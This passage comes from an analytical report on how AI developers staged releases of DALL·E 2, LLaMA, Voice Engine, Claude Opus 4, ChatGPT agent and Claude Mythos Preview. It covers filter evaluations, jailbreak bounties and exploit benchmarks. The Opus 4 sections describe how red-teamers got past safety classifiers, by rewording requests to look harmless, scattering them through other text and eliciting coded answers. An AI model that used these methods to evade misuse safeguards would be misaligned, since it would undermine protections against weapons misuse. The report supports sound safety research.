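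The figure also doesn't measure the main risk at issue in the decision it helped to justify. OpenAI had kept DALL·E 2 closed largely for fear of disinformation, according to Michigan Public (2022). Showing a more diverse range of people in images of firefighters doesn't make disinformation harder to produce. OpenAI said only that the filters relevant to deception had improved.

OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) announced that the company would invite 1 million people over the coming weeks, which would have taken 19 years at the previous rate of up to 1,000 a week. Users got 50 free credits in their first month and 15 a month after that, and could buy credits for 460 more images for $15. They could also sell their images, including those made during the preview. *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* points out that if the filters had needed improving, some of the preview images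 were probably unsafe.

In September OpenAI removed the waiting list. By then more than 1.5 million people were making over 2 million images a day, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). At that rate, users made as many images in a day and a half as they had in the preview's first weeks. If confirmed violations had stayed at the May rate, and users had again shared or downloaded every image, there could have been up to 300 violations a day. A safeguard has to improve as access widens just to keep the amount of harm constant, and OpenAI never published a second violation rate that would show whether this one improved.

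OpenAI's reasoning also made it hard for any result to count against expansion. In July it argued that expanding access was part of deploying AI responsibly, because it would learn more about real-world use from a larger group of users. It could invite more people if the preview went well, because it had gained confidence, or if the preview went badly, once it had improved a filter in response. Iterative deployment is a good way to find faults, but, as with GPT-2, OpenAI hadn't said what sort of fault would make it stop.

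### Did safeguards or Stable Diffusion open DALL·E 2?

In August 2022, after OpenAI had announced invitations to DALL·E 2 for a million people, Stability AI released the already leaked weights of its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Anyone who knew some Python and had a recent Nvidia graphics card could now run it at home, or use it to start a business competing with OpenAI, without paying Stability AI a licence fee. About a month later, OpenAI removed DALL·E 2's waiting list and opened sign-up.

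The timing is the best evidence that competition was responsible. In July, Michigan Public noted that it was still unclear whether DALL·E 2 would ever be fully open to the public. OpenAI then opened it within about ten weeks and cited no new measurement. Miles Brundage, the company's head of policy research, told Vox that some of its researchers had been keen to release DALL·E 2 because they saw that "others were catching up". That was in the spring, though, so it helps explain why there was a preview at all but doesn't tell us much about the decision to open access in September.

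However, OpenAI seems to have already been moving toward open access to DALL·E 2. In May, it said it hoped to admit people faster as it gained confidence in its safeguards. The Decoder's article *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects* described preparing a freely available product as a central goal of the closed test. OpenAI sped up admissions most in July, before Stability AI had released anything to the public. By September, when it ended the waiting list, it already had half a million more users than it had planned to invite. It also kept its ban on sexual and political images, which a company that cared only about keeping up with Stable Diffusion might have dropped.

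Both explanations can be true. The safeguards probably determined what OpenAI was willing to let users do with DALL·E 2, while competition and revenue from paid credits probably made it less willing to keep people on the waiting list. But the evidence is mostly the timing of events, which is a weak basis for settling the question.

Competition can also be a legitimate safety reason for widening access, since opening DALL·E 2 added less risk once people could run Stable Diffusion at home. OpenAI didn't make this argument when it dropped the waiting list, and mentioned only its own safeguards. The system card had acknowledged that demonstrating DALL·E 2 could lead others to invest more in similar technology. If it did, the preview may have helped create the competition that later made restricting DALL·E 2 less useful.

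OpenAI widened access again on 3 November 2022, when it released the DALL·E API in public beta and let developers build the model into their own products. By then, DALL·E 2 had more than 3 million users, who made over 4 million images a day (*DALL·E API now available in public beta*, 2022).

DALL·E 2's safeguards seem to have held up fairly well. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) notes that researchers later got some sexual content past them, but reports no evidence that anyone used DALL·E 2 at scale to make fake intimate images of particular people. OpenAI's filters and account checks probably helped. But people who wanted such images had little reason to get around those filters when they could download another model and run it without any, so DALL·E 2's record might have been worse if it had been the only image generator available.

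## LLaMA and Voice Engine: a research-only release that leaked and a long limited preview

OpenAI chose when to widen access to GPT-2, GPT-3 and DALL·E 2. Meta lost that choice with its language model LLaMA, which leaked a week after the company released it to researchers in 2023. In March 2024, OpenAI previewed voice cloning, which generates speech in a particular person's voice, and it was still keeping the technology from most customers in late 2026. Neither company had named a date or a measurable result that would end its restrictions.

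### LLaMA's week as a research model

Meta announced LLaMA, a set of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. It said it wanted researchers to work on known faults of such models, including bias, toxic output and false statements. Meta gave the weights, under a non-commercial licence, to applicants it approved case by case. Applicants could be researchers, government officials or members of civil society, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. Those approved ran LLaMA on their own machines and could fine-tune it however they liked.

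On 3 March somebody posted a download link for LLaMA on the message board 4chan, and copies spread quickly. CyberScoop reported that a user had proposed adding the link to Meta's page on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Vice called the leak the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model.

The leaked copies of LLaMA spread through BitTorrent, where people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others. Meta sent copyright takedown requests, which can make a website remove a copy or a link, but there was no central server to shut down.

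### Why approving recipients one by one could not hold

Meta approved which researchers received LLaMA, but its only control over whether they passed the model on was a licence that they might ignore. If Meta had identified whoever leaked the model, it could have sued them, but it couldn't have recovered the copies.

The risk also grows with every approval. If each of n recipients independently has a probability p of leaking the weights, through bad faith or a stolen laptop, the chance of at least one leak is

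1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose Meta had vetted people so well that each recipient had only a one in 1,000 chance of leaking the model. The chance of a leak would be about 10% with 100 recipients and about 63% with 1,000. To keep the risk at 5% with 1,000 recipients, Meta would have needed people with about a one in 20,000 chance of leaking, which no application form can establish. OpenAI had shared the full GPT-2 with four partner organisations before releasing it publicly. If each had a one in 1,000 chance of leaking it, their combined risk would have been 0.4%.

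Vetting that is 99.9% reliable would be excellent for hosted access, where a dishonest customer can misuse only their own account, but inadequate for giving copies of the model to a large group.

After the leak, Meta's terms mainly restricted people who were willing to obey them. Stanford University researchers had fine-tuned LLaMA to follow instructions, creating Alpaca, but they withheld its weights while they discussed releasing them with Meta. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes the irony that bad actors would use the leaked model while conscientious researchers respected the licence. The licence probably still discouraged established companies from building products on LLaMA, but Meta didn't need to worry about those companies.

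### The senators' letter and Llama 2

On 6 June 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leading Democrat and Republican on a US Senate subcommittee on technology and the law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In the letter (U.S. Senate, 2023), they put "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread widely. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered hosting the model or letting researchers run it in a restricted environment on Meta's own systems. They wanted answers by 15 June.

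The senators acknowledged that open models help outsiders find and fix faults and prevent a few companies from dominating the field, but they complained that Meta had apparently done no serious risk assessment and had built few protections into LLaMA. When asked to write a note from a son who needed money to get out of trouble, ChatGPT refused and LLaMA complied.

This example shows that the protections differed, but it is weak evidence of danger, since a fraudster can write such a note without help. After three months, the senators could cite only mild misuse of LLaMA, in which people had used it to write Tinder profiles and automate conversations on the app. They also said people had already used ChatGPT for malware, phishing and fraud, so hosting a model had not prevented misuse either. Their stronger point was that OpenAI could change ChatGPT in response to misuse it found, while Meta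 could do nothing about the leaked copies.

Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to an "open science-based approach", VentureBeat reported. Meta doesn't seem to have published a reply to the senators' questions, but on 18 July 2023 it released the weights of a successor, Llama 2, under a licence that allowed commercial use. Only companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta for permission.

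Meta trained the chat versions of Llama 2 to refuse harmful requests, which addressed part of the senators' complaint, although users could remove that training cheaply. It also no longer tried to limit access to researchers. The leak may have influenced this decision, but Meta had business reasons too. According to the U.S. Senate letter, Meta's chief AI scientist had already described open models as key to the company's commercial success. Meta cited no finding from the research release showing that it was safe to let everyone use a stronger model.

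### Voice Engine: a public model with a private feature

OpenAI developed its voice-cloning model, Voice Engine, in late 2022. It could read text aloud in a voice close to a particular person's, given a 15-second recording of them. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) explains that the model needed no further training for each speaker. It started with random noise and refined it step by step into the sound of that person reading the text.

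The public was using Voice Engine before OpenAI announced it. It powered ChatGPT's voice mode from September 2023, and from November developers could use it to read text aloud in six preset voices, each based on a 15-second sample from a professional actor. OpenAI restricted only the feature that let users supply a recording of somebody else.

OpenAI began testing Voice Engine privately with a few partners in late 2023. It planned to offer it to 100 developers on 7 March 2024, with prices already set, according to TechCrunch reporting relayed by BGR. The developers' apps had to provide a social benefit or use the technology in innovative and responsible ways. OpenAI postponed the launch and applied to trademark the name on 19 March. On 29 March it announced that it would preview the model but not release it widely, because cloned voices were especially risky in an election year (Fortune,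 2024). OpenAI seems to have become more cautious quite late, and it didn't explain what had changed.

OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) describes partners including the video company HeyGen, which translated speech while keeping the speaker's voice, and Livox, which makes communication apps for people who cannot speak. Doctors at the Norman Prince Neurosciences Institute in Rhode Island used audio from a school project to recreate the voice of a young patient who had lost fluent speech to a brain tumour.

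All partners had to get explicit, informed consent from the original speaker and tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated. They could not let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI also embedded a watermark in the audio so that recordings could be traced, and monitored how partners used the model. In its two 2024 posts, OpenAI described what some partners had built but gave no figures on attempted impersonation or on how well the watermark worked.

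### The conditions for release, and what happened to them

OpenAI named two safeguards that it thought should accompany any broad release of voice cloning: a check that the speaker was knowingly adding their voice, and a "no-go voice list" to block voices too similar to those of prominent figures. It also urged society to prepare, and its most concrete suggestion was to phase out using customers' voices as passwords for bank accounts. It never said that the model's release depended on banks doing this.

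| What OpenAI called for in March 2024 | Who could do it | Position by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A check that the speaker knows and agrees | OpenAI | In place for approved customers |
| A no-go list of prominent voices | OpenAI | Not mentioned in its guide for developers |
| An end to voice-based bank security | Banks | No target or deadline from OpenAI |
| Laws and policies to protect people's voices | Governments | No target or deadline from OpenAI |
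| Better tools for tracing the origin of recordings | Technology and media companies | No target or deadline from OpenAI |

In June 2024 Voice Engine was still not widely available, and OpenAI said it would restrict its newer model GPT-4o to preset voices as well. In March 2025 OpenAI was "exploring ways" for developers to bring their own voices. According to its *Changelog*, OpenAI first offered custom voices to "eligible customers" on 15 December 2025, more than 20 months after the preview. A week later, in *Updates for developers building with voice*, Salama (2025) described this as broader access but told interested customers to contact OpenAI's sales team and didn't say who was eligible.

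By then customers were using newer audio models, so OpenAI never broadly released voice cloning on the model it had previewed. Anything it had learned from the partners about misuse was based on the older system.

OpenAI extended custom voices to its conversational model GPT-Live-1 in September 2026. In October it let every API customer create a voice from a written description, such as "a calm, reassuring adult voice". This feature needs no recording of a real person, so it differs from voice cloning. OpenAI had listed no wider access to cloning by 5 November 2026. When GPT-Live launched in ChatGPT in July, ChatGPT's voice mode still used preset voices, with protection against imitating real people (Finance.ua's *OpenAI запустила GPT-Live*).

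For the consent check, the speaker records a set sentence stating that the voice is theirs and that OpenAI may make a synthetic version of it. The customer uploads this recording with a separate voice sample of up to 60 seconds, and OpenAI rejects the request if the wording differs or the two voices don't match. A fraudster therefore can't clone a politician's voice from a televised speech alone.

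But the fraudster could use another company's tool to make the politician's voice read the consent sentence, and the two recordings might then match perfectly. OpenAI's guide for developers doesn't describe a test for synthetic consent recordings, though OpenAI may have one that it doesn't publicise. A no-go list would block a famous voice even if the consent looked genuine, but it wouldn't protect a private person whose relatives a fraudster wants to deceive. For now, the main protection is probably that OpenAI approves each customer.

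OpenAI has met the consent condition in a reasonable form, but there is no public evidence that it has met the condition about prominent voices. It hasn't broken its word, because it set these conditions for broad deployment and cloning is still restricted. However, it widened access in December 2025 without reporting on any of the conditions, and an outsider could not have used them to predict the timing.

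### What rivals offered meanwhile

When OpenAI announced the preview, several start-ups were already selling voice cloning, some to the general public, according to the news report reposted in Value The Markets' *OpenAI reveals Voice Engine*. By June 2026, customers of Elon Musk's xAI could upload a voice sample and use the cloned voice immediately if they were in the United States but outside Illinois, which has a strict law on biometric data.

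The harm OpenAI feared had already happened. Shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received automated calls that imitated President Biden's voice. The caller had almost certainly used another tool, since only OpenAI and a few partners had access to Voice Engine. In February the US Federal Communications Commission made AI-generated voices in such calls illegal, according to Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine*.

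This weakens the case that OpenAI's restriction prevented much fraud. The restriction would have prevented more if Voice Engine was noticeably more convincing or easier to use than its rivals, but OpenAI published no comparison. It also burdened honest users less than it might have, since a hospital outside the preview could try another supplier.

The preview makes more sense as a warning. OpenAI had been demonstrating the technology to senior policymakers since the summer of 2023, and a company gets more attention by announcing that it will hold back its own product than by advising banks to change their security. Judging whether the warning worked would require knowing how many banks changed their systems because of it, and OpenAI gave no sign that it was tracking this.

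### Previews without an exit condition

An exit condition is a date or a result that a developer commits to in advance as the end of a preview. OpenAI had good reasons to avoid one in March 2024. It couldn't know how quickly voice cloning or the tools for detecting it would improve, and a fixed release date might have forced it to release a dangerous product. But it could have set a date for a decision instead, for example by promising to publish its test results within a year and then either widen access or explain what was still missing.

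OpenAI could easily have turned the consent check into a measurable condition. It could have hired outside testers to try to register other people's voices without permission, and required that fewer than one in 1,000 attempts succeed. If 3,000 varied attempts had all failed, OpenAI could have been about 95% confident that it had met that standard for the kinds of attacks tried. It would have had to repeat the test as rival cloning tools improved, but customers and critics would have known what condition it was waiting to meet.

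Bank security is harder, because OpenAI can't make banks change. A developer that makes release depend on other people's preparations needs to specify how much preparation is enough. For example, it could require that the ten largest American banks have dropped voice passwords. Otherwise it can cite unprepared banks for as long as it wants to delay release, then ignore them once it decides to sell the product.

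Even if Meta had set an excellent test for widening access to LLaMA, a link to the model would still have appeared on 4chan a week after the research release. Conditions for ending a restriction matter only while the developer can enforce it. Unlike Meta, OpenAI could still enforce its limits on Voice Engine, but this also meant that nothing forced it to decide whether to widen access, and its customers could wait for years without knowing what would end the preview.

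## Claude Opus 4 (2025): misuse filters tested on a weaker model first

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 to paying customers in May 2025 without a restricted preview. Classifiers checked customers' requests and the model's answers and blocked help with biological weapons. Only customers Anthropic had vetted could get exemptions. Anthropic had developed the classifiers on weaker models and paid outsiders to attack them on those models, so its case for the release depended partly on how well the results would apply to a stronger model.

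### How the classifiers work

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic builds its classifiers. The company starts with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what the model may and may not help with. The rules for chemical weapons, for example, allow explanations of high-school chemistry and common medications but prohibit help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. The rules about harmless topics are meant to stop the classifiers from blocking everything that mentions chemistry.

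A language model that has not been trained to refuse requests then writes examples of both permitted and prohibited requests and answers. Anthropic translates and rewords these examples, disguises some of them with known jailbreaks, and has the model invent new attacks. The company also adds harmless text from contractors and trains two classifiers on the combined set.

One classifier checks each request before the model answers, including for attempts to agree on a code that would hide the answer's meaning. The other checks the answer as the model writes it. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and it cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. Customers can therefore start reading an answer before it is finished.

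Both classifiers are separate from the model they protect, so Anthropic can cover a new kind of weapon by writing new rules, generating new examples and retraining the classifiers, without changing the model.

### Attacks on the Claude 3.5 versions

Anthropic first tested a prototype of the filters on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that could extract answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours trying, plausibly between about 3,200 and 7,400. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as an unrestricted model's answer.

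None of the 113 submitted reports answered all ten questions to that standard, though nine answered more than six. The most successful participants reworded questions to look harmless, or got the model to give very long answers that scored points because of their length. Some of the high scores therefore reflect weak grading more than weak classifiers. Participants also found an engineering fault that let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the second classifier had flagged an answer.

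The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which made it far too strict to sell. Its good record is therefore little evidence of how a version customers would tolerate might perform.

Anthropic then built a version with smaller classifiers and more rules about harmless topics, and tested it with automated attacks about chemical weapons. On an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 86% of the attacks worked without the classifiers and fewer than 5% worked with them. The classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000, and increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%. They refused harmless questions about chemistry more often than ordinary conversations overall.

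These attacks were fixed, so nobody could adjust them after seeing what the classifiers blocked. Participants could adjust theirs in a public challenge that Anthropic ran from 3 to 10 February 2025, according to The Decoder. The challenge had eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) records that 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question and four answered all eight. Those four took an estimated 50 hours on average, and none took less than 33. Anthropic later counted one universal jailbreak from its bounty programme, presumably because the other winners had used different tricks for different questions.

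Participants in the challenge could submit an answer and learn whether it was good enough, and everyone who solved the sixth question needed at least 40 rounds of this feedback. A real attacker wouldn't have that help, and one with no scientific training would have to guess whether the model's instructions were right. But participants had a week, and a determined group could take months.

Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had made a single universal jailbreak the goal, since an attack that worked on only some of the questions would still expose worrying gaps. Anthropic answers that an amateur would need dozens of detailed answers over weeks or months to build such a weapon. This is plausible for a long project, and it explains why Anthropic didn't treat 339 successes on one question as a disaster. But Anthropic admits that its safeguards offer less protection if a little help is enough,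 and whether it is enough depends on the model.

### Why Anthropic used the classifiers on Opus 4

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its written rules on dangerous capabilities, a model crossed a capability threshold if it could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use these weapons. Such a model needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections against misuse by customers and theft of the weights. Anthropic had released the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the weaker ASL-2 rules.

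Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some tests related to biological weapons, and some outside testers said it behaved unlike any model they had tested before. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold, but couldn't rule it out. It applied ASL-3 protections as a precaution and said it might remove or adjust them if further testing showed they were unnecessary. It also wanted practice running the protections before a later model made them essential.

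This was a clearer condition for release than OpenAI had set for GPT-2 or DALL·E 2, because Anthropic had written down in advance what level of ability would require stronger safeguards. The standard for those safeguards was much vaguer. The policy required them to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model, which Anthropic interpreted as putting significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm. Anthropic said nobody could yet reliably quantify the risk, so it made a qualitative judgment about its own product.

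### What Anthropic tested again

The system that shipped with Opus 4 differed from the one in the public challenge in at least four ways. It guarded a stronger model, and it initially covered only biological weapons, while the challenge had tested chemical ones. Its classifiers were smaller, and Anthropic had set them to block fewer harmless requests. Anthropic acknowledged that it could not guarantee the shipped system would be as robust.

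According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company paid outsiders to attack the ASL-3 classifiers on Sonnet 3.7, and moved the bounty programme to Opus 4 when it released that model. Before the launch, its staff and outside partners also tested near-final versions of the system. They found a small number of jailbreaks that might have been effective, and Anthropic said it had a fix for each.

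Anthropic also ran automated tests. The near-final classifiers blocked 99.7% of 10,000 disguised versions of 25 harmful biology questions. They also blocked 98.3% of the successful attacks saved from earlier bounty testing, compared with 93.1% for the older system, which had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming. This is a real improvement on known attacks, but it doesn't show how the new classifiers would do against someone trying to beat them specifically.

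Another weakness is that Anthropic used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer the 25 questions in the comparison with the older classifiers. Anthropic also dropped disguises that were too complicated for an unrestricted model to understand, which is sensible because a disguise that confuses the model is useless to an attacker. But if it used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for this screening too, it would have dropped disguises that Opus 4 could have understood.

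Anthropic ran a small experiment to test whether a successful jailbreak would help people plan how to obtain an infectious virus. The 24 participants had scientific training but no biology experience. Eight could only search the internet, eight had an unrestricted model, and eight had a protected model with a working jailbreak. The unrestricted group did significantly better than the others, while the jailbreak group did no better than the internet group. With only eight people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Anthropic also warned against assuming that every jailbreak degrades a model's answers this much.

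Finally, Anthropic tested how fast it could respond to new attacks. It split about 16,000 red-teaming prompts by date, generated variations on the earlier half, and retrained a classifier on them. The success rate of the later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Training took 30 to 40 minutes and checking took another hour or two, though getting a new classifier to customers could take days. The retrained classifier also blocked 21.5% of a set of advanced biology questions, up from 17.9%, so each retraining may make the model less useful to biologists.

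Anthropic expected good, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available no more than one day in every five to ten, or up to 73 days a year. A single jailbreak would be enough for an attacker who could get a complete plan in one afternoon. But if each jailbreak lasts only a day or two, an attacker who needs months of advice has to keep finding new ones, and each attempt risks detection.

### The 2026 classifiers

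By January 2026 Anthropic had found two general weaknesses in the first classifiers. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless text and have the model put it back together. They could also get the model to answer in coded language that looked harmless to a classifier that hadn't seen the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement, an "exchange classifier", that reads each answer together with the request.

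This increased the compute needed for the safeguards by about 50%, so Anthropic added a lightweight first check that passes only suspicious conversations to the better classifier. In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a simple formula for finding signs of harmful content in the numbers the protected model computes as it writes. The probe needs almost no extra compute because the model computes those numbers anyway. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to the better classifier.

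| Safeguards | Model they protected | Cost compared with the first row | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two-stage system | Claude Opus 4 | 28% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Two-stage system with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 |

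(A high-risk jailbreak answered more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model.)

The fall in cost is large and convincing. The evidence that the final system is harder to break is weaker because the counts are small. At the first system's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Anthropic had also changed the questions and the rewards by then.

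Much of the improvement in false positives came before the redesign. Cunningham and colleagues compare the new refusal rate of 0.05%, measured on a month of real traffic, with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but their own figure for the first system in the table is 0.073%.

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. The bounty programme hadn't found one in the two-stage system either, but experts outside the programme found one, using automated tools and a lot of effort. When a bounty finds no universal jailbreak, the strength of that evidence therefore depends on who took part and how hard they tried.

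### OpenAI's biology safeguards

OpenAI made a similar decision two months after Anthropic. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run code, and treated it as having "High" biological and chemical capability under its Preparedness Framework. A High rating means a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company had no definitive evidence that the model could do this and applied the rating as a precaution.

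OpenAI also used two stages. A fast classifier checked whether a conversation was about biology, and if it was, a slower reasoning model assessed whether the content was dangerous. OpenAI's first stage checks only the topic, unlike Anthropic's, which checks for signs of harm or a jailbreak. OpenAI's system also checked the agent's use of external tools, which a filter for an ordinary chatbot wouldn't need to do.

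The topic classifier caught 96% of biology content in tests. The reasoning model caught about 84% of dangerous content in a deliberately difficult set, and about a third of the items it flagged there were false positives. OpenAI had also trained the agent itself to refuse, and it answered safely on 88% of the hardest prompts. If these layers failed independently, about 2% of the hardest requests would get a dangerous answer. This is only a rough estimate because the test sets differed. The true figure could be much higher because a trick that gets past one layer may also help get past the next.

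The UK AI Security Institute tested early versions of these safeguards for OpenAI, beginning with an older model, o3. The institute had access to internal material that attackers wouldn't see, including the monitoring model's reasoning. Over four rounds, it found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI patched all seven, but had not yet given the institute the updated system for further testing when it published the system card.

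OpenAI needed its test results to generalize less far than Anthropic did. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* notes that the agent performed much like o3 on OpenAI's evaluations. Its new tools changed what it could do more than any increase in its underlying ability did.

OpenAI was still building its verified access programme when it launched the agent. It planned to give approved customers, such as biodefence researchers, detailed answers on dual-use biology while still blocking requests whose only plausible use was weapons. OpenAI also rated GPT-5 High, again without definitive evidence that the model had crossed the threshold, according to a copy of its announcement kept by ConductAtlas. It was still publishing about a bounty for biology jailbreaks in July 2026.

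### What carries over to a stronger model

The written rules carry over best to a new model, because whether a request amounts to help with a biological weapon doesn't depend on which model receives it. Training examples built from those rules also carry over, as do saved attacks, which a developer can rerun on the new model in hours. Monitoring staff and procedures remain useful too. OpenAI tested its own by sending two days of red-teaming traffic to its reviewers, who banned the accounts of everyone active in that period without needing to know how the model worked.

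A classifier that reads only text can also protect a new model without being retrained. Cunningham and colleagues compare classifiers on Sonnet 3.7 with classifiers on Opus 4 and argue that the difference between the models hardly matters, because the classifiers provide most of the protection. They rely on a result from Sharma and colleagues, who ran a sample of prompts from the first bounty through Claude 3.5 Sonnet. About 16% succeeded with no safeguards and 14% after refusal training. Adding the request classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the answer classifier cut it to 0.5%.

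This supports moving the classifiers to a new model. It also makes the evidence better than OpenAI's was for GPT-2, when OpenAI judged the full model partly by how people used smaller ones, because Anthropic could put much the same safeguard on both models. But the result comes from a single model, and it shows only that the classifiers mattered more than refusal training on that model. It can't show that they would work equally well when a stronger model writes the answers.

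Filter results from a weaker model might not hold for a stronger one. One reason is that disguising a request usually makes the answer worse, which provides part of the protection. In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4 scored 74% on difficult science questions, but only 32% under one type of disguise and 49% under another. A more capable model may lose less accuracy under the same disguise, so an attack that degraded the old model's answers too much to be worthwhile could become worthwhile on the new one, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

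Refusal training is part of the model, so a developer has to measure its effect again for each new model. On the hardest biology prompts, OpenAI's smaller model o4-mini answered safely 78% of the time, compared with 88% for the newer ChatGPT agent. OpenAI couldn't have known the newer model was safer without running the test. Anthropic's cheapest safeguard, the probe, is the hardest to reuse. It has to be rebuilt for each model because the numbers it uses have a different meaning in another model.

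A new model may also help people attack its own safeguards. Some participants in the first bounty used other language models to develop their jailbreaks. A model that is better at planning and programming could produce and test many more attempts than a person, so the 50 hours people needed in February 2025 isn't a safe estimate for later years.

Each answer the classifiers miss can also do more harm when the model is stronger. Sharma and colleagues use a simple model in which a weapons project has many steps and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each one. If the attacker needs ten detailed answers, the chance of getting them all is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. If a stronger model produces a plan that needs only five, the chance rises to 0.6⁵, or about 8%, even though the classifiers let through the same share of requests. A developer may therefore need a much lower failure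 rate on the new model than it accepted on the old one.

Tests on a weaker model are better at revealing faults than at ruling them out. OpenAI learned of specific faults to fix in ChatGPT agent from the seven attacks in the UK AI Security Institute's testing. It would have learned much less from a clean record on o3, as with GPT-2's smaller versions.

In 2025 Anthropic promised that a senior official would reconsider its assumptions about attackers and safeguards before it deployed any new model or offered access in a significantly new form. That is a useful check, but Anthropic didn't commit to a minimum amount of new red-teaming or a maximum failure rate for the classifiers. It could have specified both, for example by requiring 1,000 hours of attacks on the new model itself. It faced the same choice when it put cyber filters on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

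## Claude Mythos Preview (April to June 2026): access for selected defenders

When Anthropic sold Claude Opus 4 to the public in 2025, it relied on classifiers to block the most dangerous answers. In April 2026 it had a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, but no safeguards it thought strong enough for a public release. It gave about 50 organisations access to the model so that they could find and fix flaws in important software, and in June it invited about 150 more.

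### Why Anthropic held the model back

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of the model on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own systems. They found that it could discover unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write working attacks that exploit them. Engineers with no security training asked it for an attack in the evening and had one by morning. On 7 April Anthropic announced the model and said it didn't plan to make it generally available.

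Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically to hack. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes the skill to general improvements in coding and reasoning, which every other leading developer was also pursuing. The Anthropic researchers expected such models to favour defenders in the long run, but thought attackers might benefit first if developers released them carelessly. In June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, which would roughly limit the defenders' head start to that period.

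Anthropic states in the system card that its decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview from general release did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had governed the safeguards on Opus 4. The company could therefore act on a danger without waiting for its policy to require it, but it also had no written rule for when to end the restriction.

### Mythos Preview against Opus 4.6

Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, to write exploits for flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control of the processor in 29 more attempts. The researchers don't give exact numbers of attempts, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much. A more important limitation is that they tested a copy of Firefox's engine without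 the sandbox, the barrier that keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer.

In a second test, the models had one try at each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly 1,000 open-source projects. The researchers graded the worst crash on a scale from 1, a simple crash, to 5, complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 exceeded level 2 only once, reaching level 3. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched programs.

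Outside academics soon published harder tests, and *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. ExploitGym gives a model 898 known flaws and two hours to exploit each one, with some standard defences switched off. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and Opus 4.6 on 15. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in the Chrome engine that runs web pages' code, and keeps its sandbox on. Mythos Preview took full control in 21 cases, while no other model did so under the same conditions. Anthropic ran the Claude trials itself, but ExploitBench's creators checked the transcripts.

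The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether models could carry out a complete attack on a simulated company network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. In May, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulation, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

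Going from three successes to six is weak evidence of improvement by itself. If both versions had the same 45% chance of success, the newer one would succeed at least three more times than the older one about one time in eight. The newer version's success on the second simulation makes a real improvement more likely.

AISI's test networks had no staff watching for intruders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside, but it couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

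### Could outsiders check the claims?

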